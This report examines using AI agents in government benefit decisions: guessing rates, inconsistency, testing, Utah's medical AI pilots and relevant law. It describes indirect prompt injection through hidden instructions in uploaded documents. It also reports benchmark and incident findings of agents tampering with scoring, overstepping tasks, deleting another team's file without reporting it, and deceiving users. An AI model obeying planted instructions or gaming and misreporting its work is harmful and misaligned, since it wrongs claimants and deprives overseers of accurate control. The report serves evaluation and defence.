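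None of this matters if people don't know that software was involved. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes a tool that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement uses to find people to deport. The tool gives each address a confidence score, but an officer testified in an Oregon case that he did not know what data its recommendations came from. Police also stopped several drivers because of an algorithm, and the drivers learned the real reason only by making inquiries or going to court. Laperruque's examples are scores and matching tools, but an agency could hide an agent's role in the same way.

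### Guessing when the answer is missing

Language models also have faults that the older tools did not, and the best known is that they make things up. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, measures this in *AA-Omniscience*, a test of 6,000 factual questions in six fields. The test's "hallucination rate" looks only at the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, and is the share of those on which it guesses instead of admitting that it doesn't know.

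The two highest figures in the table come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the next two come from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The lowest come from the company's results page. "Effort" is a setting that controls how much work the model does before it answers.

| Model | Effort | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Maximum | 59% |
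| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | Maximum | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | High | 4% |

A model can answer many questions correctly and still guess often on the rest. GPT-6.2 Astra answered more questions correctly than any other model except Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Suppose one model answers 750 of 1,000 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest, while another answers only 500 correctly and guesses wrongly on 4% of the rest. An agency that chose the first model would get about 148 wrong answers instead of 20.

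The test measures recall of general facts, whereas an agent working on a case can look at the file and the policy manual, so these rates do not mean that a model would get 59% of benefit cases wrong. The rates also depend heavily on the test. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that when OpenAI launched the earlier GPT-6 Astra in September, it announced a hallucination rate of 4.2% from a different test, then changed the figure to 2% about three hours later.

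The test does measure how readily a model guesses, which matters when a file is incomplete. If the March payslip is missing, the agent should ask for it. A model prone to guessing might assume that March was like February, which is close to what Robodebt did when it filled in fortnightly income with an average. Nobody can tell from general questions how often that would happen in a benefits office, but a model that guesses freely is a riskier choice than one that rarely does.

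Artificial Analysis (2025) blames guessing partly on tests that reward correct answers without penalising wrong ones, which gives developers a reason to train models to attempt every question. An agency could create the same problem by judging an agent on how many cases it closes.

### Different answers to the same case

Unlike a fixed rule, a language model may not give the same result every time. In *Read and Ignore*, Claude Sonnet 4 produced a document or set itself a task in about a third of the runs in which it was free to choose what to do.

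If a model approved a borderline claim 70% of the time, two people with identical claims would get different decisions 42% of the time. People are inconsistent too, as New York's lenient and strict bail judges show. But a claimant who loses by chance has a reasonable complaint, and an agency would struggle to defend a decision that changed when somebody reran the case.

Running a model with less randomness helps it decide identical files the same way, but two files with the same facts are rarely worded identically. Artificial Analysis has a test of whether a model's decision stays the same when somebody rewords or reorders the options. An equivalent test for a benefits office would check whether an applicant with poor English gets the same answer as a fluent applicant in the same circumstances. Group bias could also enter this way, even if nobody records race or nationality, because names,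 addresses and ways of writing can hint at a person's background.

The model itself may also change. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, and by mid-November OpenAI had released its successor. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* now lists the older model as deprecated. Newer versions can be worse at some tasks. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a test of questions about software code, because it was more likely to leave out key facts. A model that did the same in case summaries would be seriously worse than the one it replaced.

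Suppliers announced these changes, but an agency may have no choice about them. Kozachek and Srivastava had to replace one of their models partway through the study because the provider stopped offering it. An unannounced change would be worse, since staff would keep relying on tests of a model they no longer had. An agency can avoid such changes by running a model on its own computers, as Moon and colleagues did, though it may have to accept a weaker one.

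### Instructions hidden in an applicant's documents

A language model receives both its instructions and its evidence as text. An applicant could therefore upload a bank statement containing an instruction to approve the claim, written in white so that the official wouldn't see it. The model would read the instruction and might follow it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. It would be a particular problem for benefits agencies, which have to accept documents from strangers.

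The victim could also be somebody else. In a child-welfare case, an angry former partner might submit a letter with hidden instructions to rate the other parent as dangerous.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a security company that tests AI models, includes a test for this kind of attack. The company also pays members of the public to try to make models break their rules. In its November 2026 contest, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% against the hardest model to 11.4% against the easiest. Those attempts included methods other than hidden instructions, and people competing for prizes are more skilled than most applicants. Even so, if attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 times against the hardest model would have a 26% chance of succeeding at least once.

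### Actions beyond the task

The most serious new fault is that an agent may do something nobody asked for. Gray Swan also measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with each variant repeated five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one run, an agent asked to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

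GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, a difference too large for an agency to ignore.

But an average rate doesn't show how cheating is spread across scenarios. A model with a rate of 8%, like Google's Gemini 4 Neon, might cheat occasionally in all 25 scenarios, or it might cheat every time in two and never in the others. If one of those two resembled clearing a backlog, 8% would greatly understate the risk for an agency that used the model for that work. Published rates may also be too low. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, treats its own counts of cheating as lower bounds because the detection software can miss some cases.

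In a benefits office, an agent might do the equivalent of deleting the shared file by closing difficult cases as "no reply" to clear a backlog. This is a guess, but the result would look very much like MiDAS, and the agency's statistics would at first improve.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both went beyond its task and used deception. Like the collections of failed government algorithms, this list can't show how often agents go wrong. In the public-service scenarios, only 0.7% of the agents' steps tested the limits of what they were allowed to do. Most of those steps were reasoning about blocked software, and few were attempts to get around the restrictions.

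Gray Swan's scenarios are not casework, so the disagreement is over how far the results apply to it. Cawley's (2026) headline, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, states one view. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives it some support, reporting that Anthropic found in August that models which had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious kinds of misbehaviour.

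*Read and Ignore* suggests that how well a test predicts a model's behavior in public-service work depends on what the test measures. Kozachek and Srivastava compared their results with 1,000 runs of the same ten models in a nearly empty set of folders. The models that produced the most there also tended to produce the most in the public-service scenarios, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.79. The correlation was only 0.19 for how often the models read the records. A low cheating rate on software tasks is therefore a good reason to shortlist a model, but it gives an agency little idea of whether the model will open a claimant's payslips before recommending that her benefits be stopped.

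## What should be tested before an agent works on real cases?

A published score for how often a model guesses or cheats can help an agency choose a model, but it can't replace a trial on the agency's own claims. Before that trial, the agency has to decide whether software should take on the decision at all. Coston and colleagues complain that ethics checklists tend to check whether a team has completed every step before release, which assumes there will be a release. They would first ask whether a model is appropriate for the task.

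### Does the decision suit automation?

In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Wang, Kapoor and colleagues object to a common kind of decision, in which a machine-learning model predicts something about a person's future and an institution treats the person accordingly, as when a court jails a defendant because of a risk score. They found 47 examples and examined eight closely, including COMPAS and the Allegheny tool. The table lists their seven objections.

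| Objection | Example |
|---|---|
| An accurate prediction may lead to a bad decision | Setting a higher bail because of a defendant's predicted risk can make reoffending more likely |
| The tool predicts a proxy | Arrests stand in for crimes |
| The people it scores differ from those in its training data | In some places that use the Public Safety Assessment, an American bail score, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the training data |
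| Nobody can predict many social outcomes accurately | People commit some crimes on the spur of the moment |
| Technical fixes leave the causes of unequal errors in place | Adjusting a bail score does not change the conditions behind different arrest rates |
| Proper appeals use up the savings | Staff have to explain scores, correct data and review complaints |
| People adapt their behaviour to the score | A rejected formula for allocating kidneys would have favoured patients whose kidneys failed young, giving them less reason to look after their kidneys |

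Wang and colleagues found some evidence for every objection in all eight cases, although for Velogica, a life-insurance score, all of that evidence was partial or circumstantial. They conclude that people should presume such systems are illegitimate until the developer or the agency justifies them.

Defenders of predictive tools can reply that the alternatives are fallible too. A judge without a risk score still has to guess what a defendant will do, using the same arrest records. Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement is noisy, costly and biased, and that agencies rarely test their written rules. They also accept that a flawed tool might be legitimate if every alternative, including switching it off, would cause other serious harm. For scarce goods such as college places, they suggest a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard, though they doubt this would suit bail.

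Their presumption is reasonable for a benefits agency, because a claimant can't take her claim elsewhere and a mistake may leave her unable to pay the rent. But it only determines who has to produce evidence, not what the evidence will show. Grimon and Mills's randomised trial in Colorado was moderately favourable to a score that relied on a proxy. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, tested the related worry that an arbitrary choice between two models could decide whether an applicant is admitted. It found no such effect, but that result doesn't address the other objections.

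This critique mostly doesn't apply to an agent that checks benefit claims, because Wang and colleagues exclude software that applies existing rules. It does apply if the agency asks the same agent which claimants are likely to commit fraud. Wang and colleagues also warn that a model trained on officials' past decisions will copy the officials' biases. The agency would do better to give the agent the written rules instead, and to treat any request for forecasts as a new proposal that needs its own justification.

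### Better predictions or more staff?

An accurate forecast is of little use to an agency that can't help the people it identifies. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) compares the benefit of better predictions with the benefit of being able to assess more people. It uses records of 274,515 German jobseekers to predict how long each would be out of work. About 15% of unemployment spells lasted more than a year, which Germany counts as long-term unemployment.

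Their model explained 15% of the variation in how long people were unemployed, which is fairly typical of social forecasts. The table shows how many of the long-term unemployed an employment office would reach if it assessed the people predicted to be unemployed the longest.

| Share of jobseekers the office can assess | Share of the long-term unemployed it reaches |
|---|---|
| 10% | 28% |
| 25% | 56% |
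| About 40% | 75% |

The model is much better than picking people at random, but an office that can assess only 10% of jobseekers will still miss most of those who need help. To compare the two ways of reaching more of them, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues calculate a ratio:

ratio = [V(α + Δ, R²) − V(α, R²)] / [V(α, R² + Δ) − V(α, R²)]

V is the share of high-risk people the office reaches, α is the share of the population it can assess, R² is the share of variation the model explains, and Δ is a small increase. A ratio above 1 means that increasing capacity reaches more high-risk people than an equal increase in R². In the paper's simplified mathematical model, the ratio is at least 1 whenever R² is between 0.15 and 0.85, the high-risk group makes up between 3% and 50% of the population, and the office can't assess more people than that group contains. Better prediction helps most when the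 existing model explains almost nothing or almost everything.

Equal increases in capacity and R² don't cost the same, though. If the ratio is 2 but a point of capacity costs three times as much as a point of R², the office should improve the model. The calculation also assumes that false positives do no harm, which is reasonable for an offer of job training but not for a fraud investigation.

The complicated model was barely worth using in this case. Replacing it with a decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper lost only 1% to 8% of its value.

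Waiting for better data can even do harm. In *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (2025), Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe model an agency that learns more about people over time, while those at greatest risk lose their homes or drop out of school. The people who remain are harder to tell apart, so the agency may rank them less well even though its estimate for each person has improved. Delay does the most harm when risks vary widely or the agency has a large budget. This is a theoretical result, and nobody has measured the size of the effect in a real programme.

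Staff may also ignore good advice. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot in which randomly chosen caseworkers could see which job programme would probably help each client most. The caseworkers largely disregarded this information.

As well as measuring a claims agent's accuracy, an agency should test whether using the agent gets more people the right payment on time, and whether spending the same money on caseworkers would achieve more.

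### What published benchmarks leave out

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a method of scoring. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, looked for benchmarks that a government could use to decide whether to adopt an agent. They concluded from research on public administration that the tasks should be realistic, should form a process in which later steps depend on earlier ones, and should come from government or be subject to the same legal demands. The results should include the cost of running the agent and how fairly it treats different groups, as well as an overall score.

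Sorting more than 1,300 papers with a language model turned up 518 that presented a benchmark for agents. The table applies the criteria one after another.

| Requirement | Benchmarks remaining |
|---|---|
| Tests agents | 518 |
| Uses realistic tasks | 308 |
| Connects the tasks in a process | 94 |
| Covers public-sector work | 8 |
| Reports both cost and fairness | 0 |

The eight public-sector benchmarks covered courts, climate finance, logistics and security, but none covered benefit claims. Of all 518 benchmarks, only 1.9% reported fairness, and only one reported both fairness and cost.

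The middle rows are less certain. In a sample that the researchers also labelled by hand, the language model counted 27.3% of papers as testing a connected process, while the researchers counted 8.8%, so the true number is probably well below 94. The language model was stricter than the researchers about public-sector relevance, so it may have missed some relevant benchmarks. But so few papers report fairness that the last row must be close to correct.

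Testing the whole process matters because the damage may happen before or after the decision. A benchmark that covered only MiDAS's fraud rules would have missed that MiDAS sent questionnaires to accounts people no longer checked.

### Trying the agent on claims it cannot affect

Suppose an agency decides a million claims a year. It wants an agent to read each file, work out what the claimant is owed, and recommend paying, refusing or asking for another document.

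The agency first has to define a correct decision. Written rules give one answer for most claims, and the agent has to get the outcome, the amount and the reason right. If it refuses a woman because of savings she doesn't have, its decision is wrong even if she was ineligible for another reason, because her appeal will address the savings instead of the real reason. If a payslip is missing, the correct decision is to ask for it. Two experts should separately decide a batch of old claims. If they still disagree about a type of claim after discussing it, the agent probably shouldn't handle that type.

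Next, the agency needs to know how often its staff are wrong. If experts recheck 1,000 randomly chosen staff decisions and find 60 mistakes, the error rate is about 6%, give or take 1.5 percentage points. The agency needs this number to tell whether an agent that gets 4% of claims wrong is better or worse than its staff. It also needs to count wrongful refusals separately, because an agent could make fewer mistakes overall and still wrongly refuse more people.

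The agency can then do a shadow run on new claims that staff are also deciding. Experts judge both sets of decisions without knowing which is which. Someone will have to put the decisions into the same short format, because a language model's prose could reveal which ones are the agent's.

Experts need to check only some of the claims. Suppose the shadow run covers 10,000 claims, and the agent and staff agree on 9,200. The experts could examine all 800 disagreements and a random 500 of the agreements. If 10 of those 500 are wrong, the agent and staff probably made the same mistake in about 184 of the 9,200 claims, with a plausible range of roughly 90 to 340. An agency that examined only the disagreements would miss these mistakes.

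The random sample also avoids the problem of selective labels. It has to include claims that the agent approved or found nothing wrong with, because nobody would otherwise reopen them.

### How many claims are enough?

An agent can make no errors in a test of 300 claims and still have a true error rate of about 1%. If the true error rate is p, the chance of 300 correct decisions in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 4.9% when p is 1%. After a perfect result, the agency can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the true error rate is below about 1%. Over a million claims, a rate just under 1% would still mean nearly 10,000 wrong decisions.

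A quick way to estimate this upper limit is to divide 3 by the number of claims without an error.

| Claims tested without an error | Approximate upper limit on the error rate (95% confidence) | Wrong decisions in a million at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The true rate may be far lower than these limits. The limits also apply only if the test claims are a random sample of those the agent will handle. If the agency tests the agent in March and many students file claims in September, the March result is weak evidence of how well the agent will handle the new claims.

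The test should include more claims from small groups than a random sample would. If only 30 of the 300 claimants had poor English, the agent could make no errors on their claims and still have a true error rate of almost 10% for people like them. The agency should add claims from such groups until it has several hundred from each, then compare error rates between groups.

Few agencies could have experts check 30,000 claims before launch. A more realistic plan is to check about 3,000 and, at first, let the agent make only decisions that staff can easily reverse. For example, asking for a missing document is much safer than stopping a payment.

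### Trying to make the agent fail

A random sample of claims will contain few rare problems, so testers should also create claims that have them. The simplest test is to give the agent the same file several times and count how often its decision changes.

They can then change a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the claimant's name. Suppose testers run each of 1,000 files twice, once under a name common among the majority and once under a name common among immigrants. The agent refuses 25 claims only under the immigrant name and 10 only under the majority name. If names made no difference, a split at least this uneven would happen less than 2% of the time, so the agency would have good reason to suspect bias. Testers can do the same with addresses, or with clumsy and fluent versions of the same letter.

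Swapping the names on files can't reveal every kind of unfairness. If the agent often misreads irregular wages, and immigrants are more likely to have them, it will make more mistakes about immigrants whatever name is on the file. To detect this, testers would have to compare the agent's error rates for immigrants and other claimants on real claims.

The agency should also plant hostile documents among the ordinary ones, including forged payslips and files with hidden instructions. Testers should check what the agent did as well as what it recommended, since it might reach the right decision but also send one claimant's records to another. When an attack fails, testers should try again, as real attackers will.

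### Starting with a lottery

If the agent passes these tests, the agency can start using it on half of its real claims, chosen at random. Staff would see the agent's recommendation for those claims and work without it on the rest. Because the split is random, a difference between the two halves in correct payments, waiting times or abandoned claims is probably due to the agent.

Comparing results before and after the launch would be much less convincing. Liu and colleagues point out that when jail populations fell after courts adopted risk scores, it was hard to separate the effect of the scores from that of wider reforms by prosecutors.

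A caseworker who handles some claims with the agent and others without it may apply what they learn from the agent to the others, which would hide part of its effect. The agency can avoid this by assigning whole offices at random, but it will need many offices.

The trial also has to be large. Experts would have to recheck about 8,000 claims in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 6% to 5%. Amsterdam's pilot had nearly 1,600 applications, far too few to detect such a difference.

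Officials should decide in advance what results would make them stop, because bad results will be easier to explain away once the expected savings are in the budget. Suppose an agency will tolerate serious errors in 0.5% of claims and commits to stopping if experts find seven in the first 500. An agent with a 0.5% error rate has about a 1% chance of making that many, while one with a 2% error rate has about an 87% chance.

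Suppliers keep changing their models, so the agency should have a set of test claims and rerun them whenever the model, the instructions or the benefit rules change. If a new model decides 9,900 of 10,000 claims as the old one did, experts can concentrate on the other 100. The agency should also withhold the test claims from the supplier and replace some of them each time, or people will gradually adjust the agent to pass the test.

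Successful appeals provide more evidence, since each one identifies a wrong decision that somebody has already investigated. The agency should record what went wrong and add the claim to its test set. But a small number of appeals doesn't mean a small number of errors. If only one in 20 wrongly refused claimants appeals, then 20 successful appeals point to about 400 wrongful refusals. Experts therefore have to keep rechecking randomly chosen claims after launch.

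### What Utah's staged checks can catch

Utah is trying something similar with medicine. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax a rule for one company so that the company can test an AI product under supervision. The office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lets Nolla Health's AI diagnose mild acne and prescribe creams and other topical treatments from an approved list. The agreement runs for 12 months and forbids Nolla from disclaiming liability for harm the AI causes.

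*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The table shows the chance that an error turns up at least once in the first two stages.

| How often the AI makes the error | Chance in the first 100 patients | Chance in the first 500 |
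|---|---|---|
| 1 patient in 20 | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 1 patient in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 patient in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |

These stages should therefore expose common errors, but they will probably miss an error that affects one in 1,000 patients. For the 101st to 500th patients, the doctor may also discover a mistake after the patient has started treatment.

The weekly sample is better at detecting a sudden breakdown than a rare fault. Suppose the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a week and a doctor checks 20. If a software update makes 10% of the prescriptions wrong, the doctor has an 88% chance of seeing a mistake in the first week. A fault that affects one in 1,000 would take about 50 weeks on average to appear in the sample, and by then the agreement would be nearly over.

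Even these figures hold only if the doctor recognises every error in the file. If a patient didn't mention a pregnancy, the doctor may know no more about it than the AI did. Doctors also can't find patients whom the AI wrongly turned away unless they review refusals as well as prescriptions.

Other Utah pilots set numerical standards in advance. For Legion Health's AI, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires a rate of agreement with doctors above 98% in the first 250 cases and above 99% in the next 1,000. The first stage therefore allows at most four disagreements. An AI that doctors would disagree with 3% of the time has about a 13% chance of passing that stage but would almost certainly fail the second. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a missed benchmark "stops the advance".

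Doctors' agreement with the AI is easier to measure than the AI's accuracy, but it doesn't prove that the AI is right. A doctor who sees the AI's recommendation first may approve a mistake they wouldn't have made alone. Utah could test for this by having doctors decide some cases before they see the AI's answer.

The state has already tightened one of its tests. An earlier pilot lets an AI from the company Doctronic renew nearly 200 common medications. The pilot could originally move to lighter supervision after 250 prescriptions in total, even if nearly all were for a few popular drugs. Now each group of medications has to reach 250 separately.

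Some critics want more than better thresholds. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot, complaining that the state had not consulted the board. The American consumer group Public Citizen objects in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that staged designs make human review "episodic rather than continuous".

Continuous review would remove much of the reason for using the AI. Occasional checks, such as reviewing a weekly sample, are probably acceptable for AI decisions about acne creams, because most mistakes will be minor and a doctor can change the treatment. They would be too weak for an agent that stops benefits, because a family could miss the rent long before its case was sampled.

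After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident, though outside testers had found potential weaknesses when they tried to misuse the system. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Doctors were still authorising every prescription renewal, so the safety record could not show how the AI would do without them.

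## What do laws and courts now require?

Utah could set numerical standards for its medical AI because each company signed an agreement with the state. Most benefits agencies follow more general rules, some of which courts developed in cases about older tools. To compare these rules, suppose an agent reads a woman's file and recommends stopping her benefit, and an official approves.

### What courts decided about earlier tools

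Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to two lesser charges. He scored as high risk on all three COMPAS scales, and the judge cited the score, along with the crime and his record, when ruling out probation. Loomis argued that he could not challenge a calculation the developer kept secret.

Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld the sentence. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016), in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, reasoned that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers listed in his report and argue that the score was wrong. The trial judge had said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score.

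But the court set limits. A judge may not use a risk score to decide how severe a sentence should be or whether to lock someone up, and the score may not be the deciding factor in whether a person can safely stay in the community. Any report with a COMPAS score must also warn the judge about four things:

1. The company keeps the calculation secret.
2. Nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population.
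3. Some studies had questioned whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
4. Such tools need constant monitoring and updating.

These limits are fairly weak. Loomis could have corrected an error in his number of arrests, but he could not have learned how much the correction mattered. A judge can also satisfy the ruling by naming a few other reasons for the sentence. In the benefits example, an official warned that the agent sometimes makes mistakes would still not know whether it had made one in this woman's case.

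In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague struck down the law behind SyRI, the Dutch fraud-detection system, partly because the system was secret. SyRI combined records from many government databases to flag people who might be committing fraud. The state did not disclose the risk model or tell people when they had been flagged, so nobody could check whether the system discriminated. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found that it did not justify such an intrusion into people's private lives. By this reasoning, an AI agent that opens only a claimant's payslips is easier to defend than one that searches everything the state holds about her.

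EU data protection law restricts decisions that software makes alone. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this restriction can cover tools that supposedly only advise. A lender had refused someone a loan after getting a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision, but the court ruled that producing the score was itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise SCHUFA, which could explain the score, would have had no duty to do so, and the lender could not explain it.

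American courts have focused on what an agency must tell people. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that the state must give welfare recipients notice with reasons, and a chance to be heard, before it stops their payments. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a federal judge in Idaho applied the same constitutional right to due process to a formula that set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. The state had cut people's budgets without properly explaining why, and at first it called the formula a trade secret. In 2016 the judge ruled that the notices were unconstitutional, as was the formula, which the state had built from flawed data. Arkansas state courts blocked a similar algorithm because officials had not properly consulted the public before adopting it.

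This last principle would probably help the woman most, because she would get the reasons while she was still being paid.

### How current rules treat the agent

The table shows whether each set of rules covers an agent whose recommendation an official approves.

| Rules | Do they cover the agent? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | Yes, if the official relies on it heavily | In force |
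| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Yes | Start in December 2027, or by August 2030 for public systems already in use |
| US due process | Yes, whatever technology the agency uses | In force |
| US federal AI guidance | Only if its output is "a principal basis" for the decision | In force, but agencies can waive it |
| UK automated-decision rules | Only if the official's involvement is not meaningful | In force since February 2026 |
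| Australian disclosure rule | Yes, if it contributes substantially to the decision | Starts on 10 December 2026 |

### The EU has strict duties that have not started

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned using AI to predict, based solely on profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban does not cover forecasts about places, predictions of administrative offences, or software that supports a human assessment based on verifiable facts linked to a crime.

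A map like PredPol's would therefore be legal, and a recidivism score that a judge reads alongside a criminal record probably would be too. The Dutch probation service used one such score, OxRec, about 44,000 times a year. An investigation found that it relied on outdated data and misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases, and the justice ministry told the service to fix it or stop using it. In early 2026, a year after the bans began, the Future of Privacy Forum noted that no regulator had announced any action under them.

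The bans would rarely apply to an AI agent that handles benefits. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives one example that would count as banned "social scoring", in which a welfare agency estimates the probability of fraud from unrelated data such as skin colour.

The agent would fall into the AI Act's "high-risk" category, which includes systems that authorities use to "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" benefits. *AI Act Documents*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, reproduces the text, and the European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives examples.

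| What the software does | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Recommends whether to pay unemployment benefit | Yes |
| Flags possible fraud for an official to investigate | Yes |
| Answers an official's legal questions about one person's claim | Yes |
| Looks up facts such as the applicant's age | No, if the official reviews them |
| Summarises medical reports | No, if the official reviews the relevant parts of the originals |
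| Translates an application | No |

By these examples, Michigan's food-aid case reader would be high-risk if an EU country used it, even though staff make every decision. The exemption for summaries is more doubtful, because it depends on officials going back to the original reports, which busy people often don't do. The Commission may change its approach, since its guidelines on these systems were still a draft in June 2026, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*.

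The supplier of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. A public agency must assess how the system will affect people's rights before using it, and tell those affected that it is in use. These duties were due to start in August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses like benefits and policing, because technical standards and national regulators were not ready.

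Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring systems already in use before 2 December 2027 into compliance. An agency that launches an agent on 1 December 2027 has two years and eight months to comply, but if it launches the same agent a day later, it must comply immediately. The extra time also covers later copies of the same system, so a second city could buy an identical agent in 2029 and still have until August 2030.

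An agency loses this extra time if the system's design changes significantly. It is unclear whether switching to a new language model counts as a significant change. If it does, few agencies that use AI agents would keep the extra time for long, because suppliers replace models so often.

### American agencies can decide that a tool doesn't count

A 2025 memo by OMB, the White House budget office, requires federal agencies to adopt safeguards for "high-impact" AI, such as testing and monitoring. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to introduce them or stop using the AI.

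FedScoop asked 28 agencies whether they had met the deadline. Some had, including the Labor Department, NASA and the VA. Others were still finishing the work or had reclassified their uses, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline. Reclassifying a use can be correct, but it is also the easiest way to comply.

The agent in the example could easily fall outside the "principal basis" test, because the agency can argue that the official also looked at the file. The government's personnel office took a similar position on hiring in August 2026. It said that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably does not need the stricter safeguards, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026).

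Agencies can also waive the requirements. *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, explains that an agency's chief AI officer grants the waivers, which the agency must publish and report to OMB. FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security's October 2026 policy goes further, letting the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement in the policy, even for prohibited uses. Publishing a waiver lets outsiders object to it, but the officer who grants it is also responsible for promoting AI in the agency.

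A larger limitation is that the memo binds only federal agencies, while states run food aid, Medicaid and unemployment benefits. A state agency still has to respect due process, so it can't avoid giving reasons by saying its software is only advisory. But due process doesn't include a list of tests to run before launch.

### Britain loosened its rules, and Australia is still writing them

Britain used to restrict most important decisions that software made alone. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows many more of them, as long as the organisation tells the person about the decision and lets them comment on it, contest it and ask for a human to step in. Stricter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as the health records used in disability benefit claims.

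These safeguards apply only if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in the decision. If an official spent half an hour checking the woman's file, she would have only ordinary appeal rights. The safeguards should apply if the official clicked "approve" after a few seconds, but she would have to find out that this had happened. Even then, the safeguards would mostly help her after her payments had stopped.

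In Australia, the Robodebt Royal Commission recommended a legal framework for automated government decisions. The government accepted the recommendation and consulted on a framework in late 2024, but had not enacted one by the end of 2025. Parliament did replace the tribunal that heard benefit appeals and revive an expert council that advises on administrative law.

A narrower change takes effect on 10 December 2026. Organisations covered by the federal Privacy Act, including most federal agencies, will have to state in their privacy policies what kinds of important decisions their software makes or substantially contributes to. The woman could learn from this that the agency uses software to help decide when to stop benefits, but not that the software had recommended stopping hers, or why. The rule would have done little to help Robodebt's victims, who mostly knew that a computer was involved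 and needed somebody to check the calculation.

### Who has the evidence?

Many of these rules depend on how much the official relied on the software, which is hard to prove. A high approval rate doesn't prove heavy reliance, since the agent may be right most of the time. How officials handled the wrong recommendations would be better evidence, but only the agency can find that out, and it may never have checked.

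Sometimes an official's use of AI may leave no record. *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026) reports that new guidance from the US National Archives exempts AI use for "personal convenience" from record-keeping rules. That is sensible when an official wants help rewording an e-mail. But if an official privately asks a chatbot whether a claimant qualifies and treats this as a convenience too, the claimant's lawyer may never find out.

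An agency has to explain its decision, but the supplier may have some of the evidence it needs, such as how the model was tested and what changed in the latest version. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with part of this problem in February 2025, when it ruled in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet that people are entitled to an explanation of how an automated decision used their data. A company that claims a trade secret has to show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much to disclose. In Wisconsin, by contrast, Northpointe did not have to reveal its calculation.

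An agency could avoid much of this by requiring test results and logs in the contract, while it still has some bargaining power. The General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for the US government, issued a standard clause for buying AI in autumn 2026. Will (2026), in *'Hallelujah'*, found that some people who commented on earlier drafts were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

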